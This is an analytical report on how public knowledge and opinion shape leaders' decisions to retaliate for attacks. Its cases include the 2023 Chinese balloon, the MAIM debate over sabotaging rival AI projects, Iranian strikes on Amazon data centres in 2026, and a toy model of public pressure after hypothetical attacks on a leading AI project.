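In early 2023, officials, the public and Congress learned on different days about a Chinese balloon carrying surveillance equipment. It entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January, crossed into Canada and reappeared over Idaho on 31 January. American forces were tracking it by then, and President Joe Biden learned of it that day. On 1 February it was over Montana, where the United States keeps nuclear missiles.

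Biden later said that on 1 February he told the Pentagon to shoot the balloon down as soon as it was safe. Senior officers advised waiting because debris could have hit people on the ground. Billings airport halted flights for about two hours that afternoon while fighter aircraft took off, which supports his account. Residents photographed a white disc in the sky, and on the evening of 2 February the Pentagon confirmed that it was a Chinese surveillance balloon.

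Members of Congress began demanding action within hours. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican speaker of the House, said that Biden could not stay silent and asked for a briefing of the eight congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive secrets. Senator Tom Cotton wanted the balloon brought down and Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing cancelled. Donald Trump wrote "SHOOT DOWN THE BALLOON!" on his social network. Jon Tester, a Democratic senator from Montana, promised to question officials before his committee.

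Blinken postponed the visit on 3 February, hours before he was due to leave. On 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. China, which called it a weather airship blown off course, protested against the use of force but did not retaliate militarily. On 9 February the House condemned China by 419 votes to 0.

Politicians were describing what Americans wanted before careful polling could have guided them. Gallup's surveys that month, mostly conducted after the shootdown, found that 15 per cent of Americans viewed China favourably, down from 20 per cent a year earlier. Biden's approval was 42 per cent, against 41 per cent in January. That figure shows no sign of public anger that he had waited to shoot the balloon down, though shooting it down may have spared him that anger.

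By Biden's account, he had decided to use force before most Americans knew the balloon existed. Publicity had a clearer effect on the diplomacy. Officials had known about the balloon for days while the Beijing visit was still planned, much as Khrushchev had known about the U-2 flights while planning to go to Paris. NBC News reported in December 2023 that, according to a former official, the original plan was to study the balloon, let it pass and never tell anyone. An administration official denied any plan to hide it from Congress and said any secrecy was meant to protect intelligence methods.

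Most of the people who called loudest for force were not the best informed. The generals who had followed the balloon from the start advised patience. The legislators who wanted it shot down learned of it at about the same time as the public, so they could not press for force while it was secret.

Publicity may also have made the next decisions quicker, because Biden had been criticised for his earlier wait. Between 10 and 12 February American aircraft shot down three more objects over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. Biden said on 16 February that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies or researchers. Other possible reasons for the quick shootdowns are that the military had adjusted its radars to notice small, slow objects, and that these ones flew low enough to endanger airliners.

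The Pentagon disclosed on 4 February that Chinese balloons had crossed the continental United States at least three times while Trump was president and once early in Biden's term. The public had not known about these flights, so it had not demanded a response. Several of Trump's senior officials said they had not known either. General Glen VanHerck, who commanded North American air defence, said that his forces had not detected the balloons and that intelligence agencies had identified the flights afterwards. Nobody could have shot the balloons down in time, so the earlier restraint is not evidence that leaders find it easier to hold back when the public is unaware.

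The case is better evidence about what happened after officials found out about the earlier flights. They could have protested publicly or announced sanctions, but did neither. The flights became a public issue only when the Biden administration was defending itself against Republicans who accused it of weakness.

The balloon is a mild case. It killed nobody, it had no crew, and shooting it down over American waters risked far less than striking China would have. Yielding to a demand to shoot it down does not show that leaders would also yield to a demand for war.

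### When insiders know and voters do not

If Saunders is right, part of D comes from people who will learn of an attack even if the newspapers don't. In the toy model, secrecy can restrain a leader with B at 6, C at 10 and D at 8 if all of D comes from voters. Suppose instead that only 2 comes from voters and 6 comes from generals and legislators with security briefings. If secrecy lowers the chance of public blame to 0.27, as in the earlier illustration, the total is 6 + 6 + 0.27 × 2, or about 12.5. This exceeds C, so the leader retaliates even though few voters know of the attack.

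But much of the damage insiders can do to a leader depends on the public knowing about the attack. A general's resignation in protest or a senator's accusation of cowardice does little damage while the attack is still classified. Suppose insiders can do 2 points of damage in private, and their other 4 depend on the public knowing. The total under secrecy is then 6 + 2 + 0.27 × 6, or about 9.6, and the leader can just hold back. In an open attack, where the chance of public blame is 0.81, the total is about 12.9.

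Secrecy still protects the leader in this example, though less, by keeping hawkish insiders from rousing the public. Insiders may instead want restraint, as the generals did over Montana, in which case briefing them helps him. Smith finds that informed opponents restrain covert operations, which suggests that they can also stop a leader from retaliating in secret.

The attacker cannot control whether insiders talk. That depends on the target's classification rules, how many people its leaders tell, and whether any of them thinks a leak is worth the risk. If each hawkish insider has a one in ten chance of leaking, three will keep the secret about 73 per cent of the time and ten about 35 per cent. A leader who wants to leave an attack unanswered therefore has a reason to tell very few people, just as John Kennedy told very few about his deal to trade away the missiles in Turkey.

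## Plans to sabotage rival AI projects, and what publics think of those projects

Most of the attacks described so far hit reactors, warships and soldiers. Since 2025 some American strategists have argued that governments will also attack one another's AI projects, and that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace.

### A threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) is the best-known version of this argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a state that built it alone might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, and that either prospect would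 lead a rival to sabotage the project before it was finished. If every government expects this, none has much to gain by racing ahead. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to broader hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. The ladder lists what a saboteur might do if milder measures fail, but not how the sabotaged state might respond.

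Their most specific claim about retaliation is that some cyberattacks leave few visible signs and can disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". This is a prediction about governments, and the chapter on deterrence does not discuss whether citizens of the sabotaged country would want revenge or whether their leaders would feel obliged to take it.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on signalling than on keeping publics uninformed. They want each government's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. This resembles the half of Carson's theory in which an attacker shows that its aims are limited. But a threat that every government knows about is hard to keep from newspapers, which makes a later attack harder to hide from voters. If Beijing had announced which American projects it would sabotage, and one of them then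 failed mysteriously, many Americans would blame China before any investigation had begun.

Two of their other recommendations might reduce public anger, though they make them for different reasons. They want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would not endanger residents. They also want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services, which inspections could help them do. Judging by the cyberattack experiments, leaders would face less pressure to retaliate after an attack that spared lives and businesses.

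### What the critics say about people at home

The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the threat of delay alone will not deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake, so the saboteur would have to threaten wider punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would move the conflict from hidden interference towards open attacks that the public would notice, though the essay does not make this connection. It mentions domestic political pressure once, as one of several things that could push leaders into taking unusual risks.

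The essay also describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI work, and both sides continued their projects more slowly. MIRI cautions that the sample is small. The players also had no voters to answer to, so the exercises cannot show whether real governments would tolerate repeated sabotage once newspapers reported it.

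Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who are associated with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that threats of retaliation could deter the sabotage itself. They note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They also say that AI attacks could be hard to attribute, which they count against MAIM because a government cannot punish an attacker it cannot identify. But a government that is unsure who attacked it can also hold back more easily, so the same uncertainty could both weaken deterrence and prevent a war.

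They briefly discuss domestic politics, which they think could push a president either toward or away from a settlement. If a president negotiated under threat of sabotage, opponents could call him weak and say he was giving in to blackmail. Anti-war feeling could instead push him into a settlement he should have refused. They also describe an alternative policy in which the United States promises massive retaliation in advance. Such a promise would add an audience cost, which would give an attacker more reason to hide its role from American voters.

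In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be left nearly powerless if only the United States built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

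Public opinion matters mainly to the last estimate. Delaney thinks the American public cares much less about dominating the world through AI than about avoiding nuclear war, and that the government would still be accountable enough to prefer a settlement. But he says hawks might still win by making a settlement look like submission. In a footnote, he doubts that public opinion has much effect on foreign policy in the short term.

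The estimate is quite sensitive to these doubts. If keeping the public uninformed raised the chance of backing down from 60 to 80 per cent, the total would rise from 25 to about 34 per cent. If an open attack enraged Americans and cut that chance to 30 per cent, the total would fall to about 13 per cent. The 80 and 30 per cent figures are invented. The real effect could be larger, because China's decision to attack would depend partly on how it expected Americans to react.

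A president could leave an attack unanswered without backing down, though, by repairing the damage and continuing the project, as the players did in the tabletop exercises. Secrecy makes this easier, since voters who don't know about an attack can't complain that he ignored it. An attacker who wants the project stopped may therefore avoid retaliation and still fail. Similarly, in Pischedda and Cheon's Polish experiment, Russia's denial made respondents less willing to give Putin what he wanted.

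Delaney suggests that a president could give in without appearing to by saying that the United States was slowing down because of its own worries about safety. This would be a cover story for restraint, much like the cover stories for attacks that Joseph and Malis describe. It could work only if the public did not already know about the sabotage, or did not connect it to the slowdown.

### How two governments talk about AI

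None of these works settles how much the public would mind an attack. That depends partly on whether AI is a prestige programme.

The American government openly treats AI development as a race. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and said the country was competing for global dominance in the technology. Trump's November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

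In 2017 Beijing set a goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country must rely on itself in AI, and in his New Year address at the end of that year he listed Chinese AI models and chips among its achievements. But Chinese officials talk less about a race than American officials do. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, and a government plan the following month focused on spreading AI through industry and public services. That effort has no end point, so it offers fewer dramatic moments than a moon landing.

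In both countries, private companies do most of the leading work. An attack on an American company's data centre would damage both a business that many voters dislike and a project that their president calls vital. Governments would probably stress the national loss if they wanted public support for retaliation, and the company's technical problems if they did not.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the model, and it roughly matched OpenAI's best available model on several tests. DeepSeek's app soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen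 called it AI's Sputnik moment.

People in China reacted with pride. Feng Ji, who produced the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, said DeepSeek's achievement could affect the nation's destiny. When DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, went home to his village in Guangdong for the Lunar New Year, he was welcomed with banners. On 17 February he joined the country's best-known entrepreneurs at a meeting with Xi. Local governments, hospitals and carmakers hurried to announce that they were using the model.

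The government adopted DeepSeek after foreigners were impressed by it, which fits O'Neill's view that prestige depends on what people think others believe. Because the government had not built the company or promised its success, it also avoided the risk of a public failure. If the model had disappointed, few people outside the industry would have noticed.

DeepSeek also provides a small test of how China reacts to an attack on such a company. On 27 January 2025 it limited new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster then relayed a security company's finding that attacks had come from internet addresses in the United States, though this doesn't establish who sent the traffic. The report gave Chinese readers someone to blame when their pride in the company was at its height, but Beijing did not turn it into a public dispute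 with Washington. Because the harm was slight and the service recovered, the episode shows little about how Beijing would react to a crippling attack.

### Trust and pride in the polls

A poll that the public relations firm Edelman published in November 2025 found that 87 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans. Self-censorship alone does not easily explain a gap this large, especially since most questions about AI are less dangerous to answer than questions about the Communist Party. But someone who trusts AI and uses a chatbot every day may still think that the police, rather than the military, should respond to an attack on the company that makes it.

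Many Americans worry about AI, but most still want their country to lead in it. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. A Gallup survey that spring, conducted with a policy group that Schmidt chairs, found that most Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

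Fear of AI may not make people want less of it in the armed forces. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. It asked about six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. In every country, support was lowest for machines that kill with no human control. People who saw AI as beneficial or held hawkish views were more supportive of its military use.

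People who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of military AI, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that some people see the risks as a reason their country needs the technology. If so, a public that fears AI could still be angry if a foreign state damaged its country's AI. But the finding is a correlation, and the survey did not ask about national pride or attacks.

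None of these polls described sabotage and asked respondents what their government should do. The closest evidence still comes from experiments on other kinds of attack.

### Unwanted neighbours

People can want their country to lead in AI and still not want data centres near them. In September 2025 a poll by the energy news site Heatmap found that 44 per cent of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, about seven in ten opposed building one for AI in their area. Some of the change may come from differences in the questions' wording, but residents in many places also complained about electricity bills, water and noise between the two polls.

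These complaints have stopped projects. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre. Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, did the same in December. The former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who lobbied for the Chandler project, had warned the city that federal rules would soon take away its power to decide.

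Local opposition to data centres weakens the idea that ordinary Americans see each one as a national symbol, but it doesn't show that they would be indifferent if a foreign state bombed one. People who campaign against a power station would probably still be furious if an enemy destroyed it, because they objected to having it near them, whereas the attack would be an insult to their country. Opponents of a data centre might also blame the company for bringing the danger to their town, so an attack could divide local people while uniting politicians in Washington.

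Anger over sabotage can fall on several people at once, as it did after a blackout in Berlin. On 3 January 2026, in freezing weather, saboteurs cut the electricity of about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in the south-west of the city. Workers finished restoring it on 7 January. A letter in the name of the Volcano Group, a label left-wing militants have used for years, claimed responsibility. It named the fossil fuel industry as the target and criticised the energy consumption of AI and data centres.

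Much of the criticism that week fell on the mayor, Kai Wegner, who had given the impression that he worked all through the first day of the blackout but later admitted that he had played tennis. Some commentators suspected that Russia was behind the letter, though officials said they had no evidence. If such an attack damaged an AI project, a government reluctant to blame a foreign state could plausibly point to activists, and at least part of the public would believe it. The Berlin attack cut power to ordinary homes, so it is only a rough guide to how people would react if activists hit a data centre and nobody else lost power.

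### Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian strikes damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict.

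Iran wanted people to know about its attack on the Bahrain site. According to Kahn, its Fars news agency wrote that Iran had deliberately targeted the site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military. The American armed forces run some of their work on AWS, including some uses of Anthropic's AI model Claude. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is unclear whether the strikes affected any military work.

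Amazon was slower to explain. It first described a localised power problem, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. It then said that "objects" had struck one of the sites and caused a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Late on 2 March it confirmed drone strikes. Its statement, quoted in Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), said the two sites in the Emirates had been "directly struck" and a drone had landed near the one in Bahrain. Fox Business reports that Amazon did not say who was responsible.

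Amazon may have delayed for ordinary reasons, such as incomplete information and the safety of its staff. But the delay shows that when a private company owns the target, the company helps decide what the public learns and when. In the Cold War cases a government could keep a clash secret by keeping its own officials quiet, but hiding an attack on a commercial data centre would also require the silence of the company, its employees and its customers.

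Customers noticed the outages almost at once. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists disruptions at several large Emirati banks, payments companies and Careem, a taxi and delivery app. The outages could not be hidden because the sites also ran services that people used every day, though many of those affected could not have known the cause in the first hours. A project that only trained new AI models might fail without the public noticing.

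On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards again named American companies, declaring 18 of them legitimate targets, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Claims Oracle Strike in UAE as Dubai Attack Fears Escalate*. An Iranian strike damaged an Amazon facility in Bahrain the next day, according to a person familiar with the situation quoted in a Financial Times report, which Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* relays. Bahrain's interior ministry blamed "the Iranian aggression" for a fire but said only that it was in "a facility of a company", according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Bahrainis therefore knew who had attacked, but their government had not confirmed what was hit.

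Dubai went further on 2 April, when its media office dismissed a claim that Iran had hit a data centre of the American company Oracle and said nobody had even attempted such an attack, according to ABP Live's *Did Iran Target Oracle's Dubai Data Center?* (2026). Oracle did not publicly confirm any damage. The denial may have been true, since Iran had reasons to exaggerate. But Gulf governments also had a strong interest in looking safe, because they were trying to attract foreign AI companies. In July, Dubai called a Reuters report of explosions in the city centre false and told people to rely on official information, according to Ata's *False report* (2026).

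The same pattern returned in Bahrain after a short-lived agreement in June to end the war. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure there (Altawell 2026, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Bahrain's military said it had intercepted several Iranian projectiles, and the authorities reported no casualties or damage (Sio 2026, *Alerts sound in Bahrain amid new Iranian strikes*). When HuffPost Greece's *Φρουροί της Επανάστασης* reported an Iranian claim to have destroyed an Amazon building there, neither Amazon nor Bahrain had commented, and nobody had confirmed a similar earlier claim.

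In these exchanges the attacker boasted and the target's side kept quiet or denied it, as in the Indian raid of 2016. If the Gulf governments wanted to avoid being drawn further into the war, their vagueness helped by leaving their citizens unsure how much damage Iran had done. But the evidence doesn't show that this was their motive. They may equally have wanted to reassure investors or keep Iran from learning where its missiles had landed.

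The strikes are also a poor test of whether people demand revenge for an attack on AI. The United States was already bombing Iran, so nobody can tell what it would have done about the data centres alone. The sites belonged to an American company but stood on Arab soil, so it is unclear whose national pride the strikes could have hurt. The data centres mostly served ordinary businesses, although the Gulf states have ambitions in AI, including a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. It is hard to establish what Emiratis and Bahrainis thought, because reports from the time quote officials, companies and analysts far more than residents.

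Sam Winter-Levy, who reviewed Carson's book, told reporters that physical attacks on data centres would become more common as AI became more important. Kahn quotes him calling the March strikes "a harbinger of what's to come".

Official silence could not hide the damage indefinitely. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon sites in Bahrain and the Emirates were still offline, months after Iran had hit them. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported that Amazon had been unable to restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates, and that customers had to move their work elsewhere.

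## Tracing public pressure after a hit on a leading AI project

Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the middle of a war, which makes it hard to tell how much anger the strikes caused by themselves. Suppose instead that the United States and China are at peace, and that one of them attacks the other's leading AI project. The attack could take three forms:

- **The faults.** A long training run, the months of computation that produce a new model, goes wrong. Engineers find out months later that someone may have caused it.
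- **The fire.** A blaze destroys a data centre without killing anyone. Investigators blame the rival, which denies it.
- **The strike.** The rival attacks a data centre, says so, and kills a dozen staff.

These incidents are imaginary, and the author inferred every range below from findings already described. The ends of each range mark what seems plausible and have no statistical meaning.

Demand runs from 0 to 10, where 10 represents the 55 per cent of Americans who wanted airstrikes in Kreps and Schneider's conventional attack scenario. The next column is the share of that demand a leader cannot safely ignore. Multiplying the two gives D in the toy model, so a demand of 10 and a share of 0.8 produce the D of 8 used before. Multiplying all four columns gives qD, the public pressure on the leader.

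| Incident and target | Public learns | Blames the rival | Demands force | Leaders must listen | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults, United States | 0.2–0.5 | 0.3–0.6 | 2–4 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.06–0.96 |
| Faults, China | 0.05–0.2 | 0.5–0.9 | 2–4 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.02–0.58 |
| Fire, United States | 0.95–1 | 0.5–0.7 | 4–6 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.95–3.4 |
| Fire, China | 0.5–0.95 | 0.1–0.9 | 4–6 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.06–4.1 |
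| Strike, United States | 1 | 0.95–1 | 8–10 | 0.5–0.8 | 3.8–8.0 |
| Strike, China | 0.9–1 | 0.95–1 | 8–10 | 0.3–0.8 | 2.1–8.0 |

If the leader gains 6 from retaliating (B) and risks 10 in escalation (C), he retaliates when the pressure is above 4.

The share of public pressure that leaders must heed is the same for all three incidents. The American range is based on experiments in which a poll moved officials by 9 to 23 percentage points, a real influence, though most did not change their position. The Chinese range starts lower because Beijing used no force after Belgrade, Hainan or Galwan. It reaches as high as the American range because none of those cases involved a deliberate attack on Chinese soil.

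### Faults that surface months later

Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage that makes a rival's AI perform poorly once it is trained. Outsiders could hardly tell this from an ordinary disappointing result, and the engineers might spend months looking for a mistake of their own.

Americans might never hear of an attack on a training run, because it serves no customers and nobody outside would notice an outage. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China* reports that consultants at the firm Gladstone AI heard of two attacks on American AI data centres while researching a 2025 report. In one, the attackers stole intellectual property. The other would have shut the facility for months if it had succeeded. Readers learned of both from the consultants, who did not name the companies.

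Disclosure rules make it harder for some owners to keep an attack secret. Since December 2023, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to investors. The report must describe the incident and its effects but need not name a culprit, and the attorney general can delay it on national security grounds. The rule covers a privately held developer's listed suppliers and investors but not the developer itself. The public could therefore learn that something went wrong without knowing whom to blame.

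Many people would blame the company. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that leading American labs were at or just below level 3 of 5 on a widely used security scale. Reuters could not verify the report. A reader who remembers that story could take faults at a lab as proof of either Chinese hostility or corporate carelessness.

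The low demand for force is based on the experiment in which 18 per cent of participants wanted to go on the offensive after a cyberattack, which converts to about 3 on the scale. *Responding to Uncertainty* gives a further reason to keep it low, since people wanted retaliation less when an attack took a long time to discover.

A president who preferred not to respond with force would also have a legal argument. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by two American law professors, argues that most cyber sabotage does not amount to a use of force under international law. The paper discusses what the United States could lawfully do to China's AI, but its argument would also apply to Chinese sabotage of American AI. It also notes that no state has claimed that Stuxnet was a use of force.

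Chinese companies disclose less to the public. Rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious incidents to the authorities within hours, and the authorities choose what to release. The Chinese public is therefore less likely than the American public to learn of an attack, but more likely to blame the rival once told.

Beijing sometimes chooses to publicise alleged attacks. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center. Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear*, an article in the state-owned *Global Times*, reports that a foreign ministry spokesman was still citing the case ten months later and complaining that Washington had never responded. Beijing's visible response to this alleged attack on critical infrastructure was protest.

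No plausible change in the first four columns brings the pressure near 4 in either country. The result reverses only if the leader's own gain from retaliating rises above about 9, and the public has little effect on that gain.

### A fire that the rival denies

Everyone would know about the fire, but they could believe it was an accident. *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, an article in the trade publication DCD, draws on a register of energy incidents. Suppose that accidental fires used to outnumber sabotage by ten to one, and that the evidence officials publish is ten times as likely if someone set the fire as if it was an accident. The two explanations would then be equally likely. If accidental fires became twice as common and sabotage did not, the same evidence would put the chance of sabotage at one in three.

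Even in a war, a strike can look like an accident. When Amazon first said that "objects" had struck its site in the Emirates, Daily Tribune's *Amazon site exposed in Middle East conflict* (2026) quoted an analyst who thought deliberate targeting unlikely and suggested that strikes on nearby infrastructure had caused the damage. Repeated strikes remove this doubt. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports a drone attack on a site in Vladimir belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. After two earlier strikes, few Russians can have taken it for an accident.

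The owner may also prefer that the damage be attributed to an accident. Property insurance commonly excludes acts of war, so a company could lose a large claim if investigators blamed a foreign state. It might also want to reassure investors and the town that hosts its other sites. These motives are this report's inference, but Amazon's slow account of the March strikes shows how much a private owner can affect the public account in the first few days.

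The range for American blame, 0.5 to 0.7, balances two experimental findings. Bloch and McManus found that a denial created real doubt when the evidence was thin. However, people whose own country had been attacked were more willing to name a culprit. Party loyalty would probably lower the figure once the accusation became a campaign issue.

Divided opinion on AI would also affect public pressure to retaliate. DCD reported in September 2026 that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, had voted to pause new data centre applications. The next month a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium, according to DCD. People who want fewer data centres might resent a foreign arsonist but see no reason to risk a war over a building they had opposed.

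The absence of deaths lowers demand, but perhaps by less than an attacker would hope. Shandler and colleagues found weaker support for retaliation when attackers only stole money. Yet Leal and Musgrave's respondents treated billions of dollars of damage much like several deaths, and Gladstone's consultants wrote of a $2 billion data centre. A demand of 4 to 6 allows for both findings. If several people had died and demand rose to between 8 and 10, American pressure would be 1.9 to 5.6, and the upper part of that range would be enough for full retaliation.

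If no one dies, the pressure stays below 4, but a leader has more than two options. The staged reply in the earlier example gained 2, risked 3 and removed three-quarters of the political damage, so it beats doing nothing once the pressure passes about 1.3. Most of the American range is above that. The most likely American response to the fire is therefore visible and limited.

That answer might come from the police. In September 2026, arsonists attacked a satellite station in Poland belonging to the American internet company Starlink. Turkish police then made 85 arrests, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. Arrests give the public somebody to punish, as the proxy group did in the West Point experiment, without punishing the sponsor.

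In China, people living nearby would film the smoke, but the outcome would depend mostly on whether Beijing called the attack an accident, which is why the range for blame is so wide. Beijing would have reasons to call it one. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokeswoman described China's AI as the result of "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Admitting that a rival had burned down a leading project would damage that image.

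Chinese security officials also worry about what an angry public might do. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put political security first among six risks from AI and warned that hostile forces could use AI to fabricate rumours and "incite confrontational sentiments". An official with that fear would probably want to shut down speculation about the fire.

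If Beijing wanted a confrontation, its leaders could create the public pressure themselves by publishing the investigators' findings. Chinese pressure reaches 4.1, just above the threshold, only if they do so and every other estimate is at its highest.

### A strike that kills staff

The attacker has claimed the strike, so it is not secret. Americans would learn of it at once, and Chinese censors could not reliably suppress a foreign government's announcement.

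The estimate of demand for force rests partly on Kreps and Schneider's figure of 55 per cent, which came from an attack that killed thousands. Shandler and colleagues found strong support for retaliation after only seven deaths. Support was similar in an autocracy. Asia Times' *How Saudis really view the US Iran war* (2026) reports a survey, taken after Iran had attacked Gulf states, in which 49 per cent of Saudis supported striking Iranian launch sites and 51 per cent opposed it. Relative to the 55 per cent, that is a demand of about 9. But half the public of a country under open attack did not want to hit back, even though Saudi Arabia had less to fear from Iran than China and the United States have from each other.

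The American pressure runs from 3.8 to 8, so nearly the whole range leads to full retaliation if the only alternative is doing nothing. If the president can choose a limited, staged reply, the result depends on how much of the public it satisfies. At a pressure of 8, the limited reply is better than full retaliation only if it removes more than about five-eighths of the political damage. Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid, which it warned of in advance, seems to have achieved that with the help of state television. But an American president would face reporters asking why nobody on the other side had been hurt.

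A leader could also retaliate in kind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Ukrainian drones disabled three Yandex data centres in October 2026 in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. The two countries were already at war, but the exchange gives other governments a precedent for a response that people can recognise as proportionate.

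An attacker that boasts may overstate what it did, which lets the target's government truthfully deny part of the claim. Futurism's *Iran Is Bombing Data Centers in Retaliation* reports that media tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed attacks on both Amazon and Microsoft facilities in March 2026, although Microsoft had suffered no outages in the region. A government could use such an error to cast doubt on the damage, but it would have more trouble disputing deaths that led to a dozen funerals.

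The Chinese range is wider, from 2.1 to 8. Its lower end resembles China's response to the 1999 bombing of its Belgrade embassy, when Beijing settled for compensation, but Washington had called that bombing a mistake. Beijing would not have that excuse if an attacker said it had meant to kill Chinese engineers, so the upper half of the range is more likely. This is the only incident where the assumption about how far Chinese leaders must listen to the public determines the result.

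### If leaders think the project decides survival

All these results assume that the leader gains only 6 from retaliating. A leader who believes that the first to build superintelligence will dominate everyone else might put the gain much higher. Once B is above C, secrecy from voters does nothing to restrain him.

The experiment by Smetana and colleagues partly supports this objection, since public opinion swayed officials less after an imagined nuclear attack than after a chemical one. If Delaney's estimates are right, Beijing, at least, could also plausibly believe the stakes are that high.

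But a leader can think the project vital without thinking retaliation vital. Retaliation helps the project only by deterring the next attack or slowing the rival, since it does not rebuild a data centre or repair a training run. Suppose that survival is worth 100, that the risk of escalation counts for 10 against retaliation, and that retaliation is worth 6 for other reasons. Retaliation is then worthwhile if it raises the project's chance of success by more than 4 percentage points. If it also adds 2 points to the chance of a war that destroys the country, the gain has to exceed 6 points. The objection therefore depends on how much a counterattack would protect the project, which might be a great deal if it deterred the rival and very little if it only provoked another attack.

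Saddam Hussein's response to the Osirak strike shows that a leader can value a programme highly and put his effort into rebuilding it in secret. But Iraq could not easily have reached Israel, while China and the United States can reach each other.

The gain also depends on what the target's leaders think the attacker wanted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI's governance team, argues that a standoff based on sabotage can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work. I infer that leaders who could see the attacker slowing its own project would also have less reason to hit back than leaders who saw it racing ahead.

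### Delay and a smaller answer

Even a leader who is determined to respond has to decide when and how, and secrecy can affect both.

Suppose that an open counterattack gains a leader 15 and risks 10, while a covert one gains 9 and risks 3. If the public knows nothing of the original attack, he replies covertly, because that leaves him 6 better off and an open reply only 5. If the whole public blames the rival and D is 8, a covert reply leaves him 2 worse off, because people never see it and he suffers the full political damage, so he strikes openly. In this invented example he retaliates either way, but keeping the original attack secret leads him to do so covertly.

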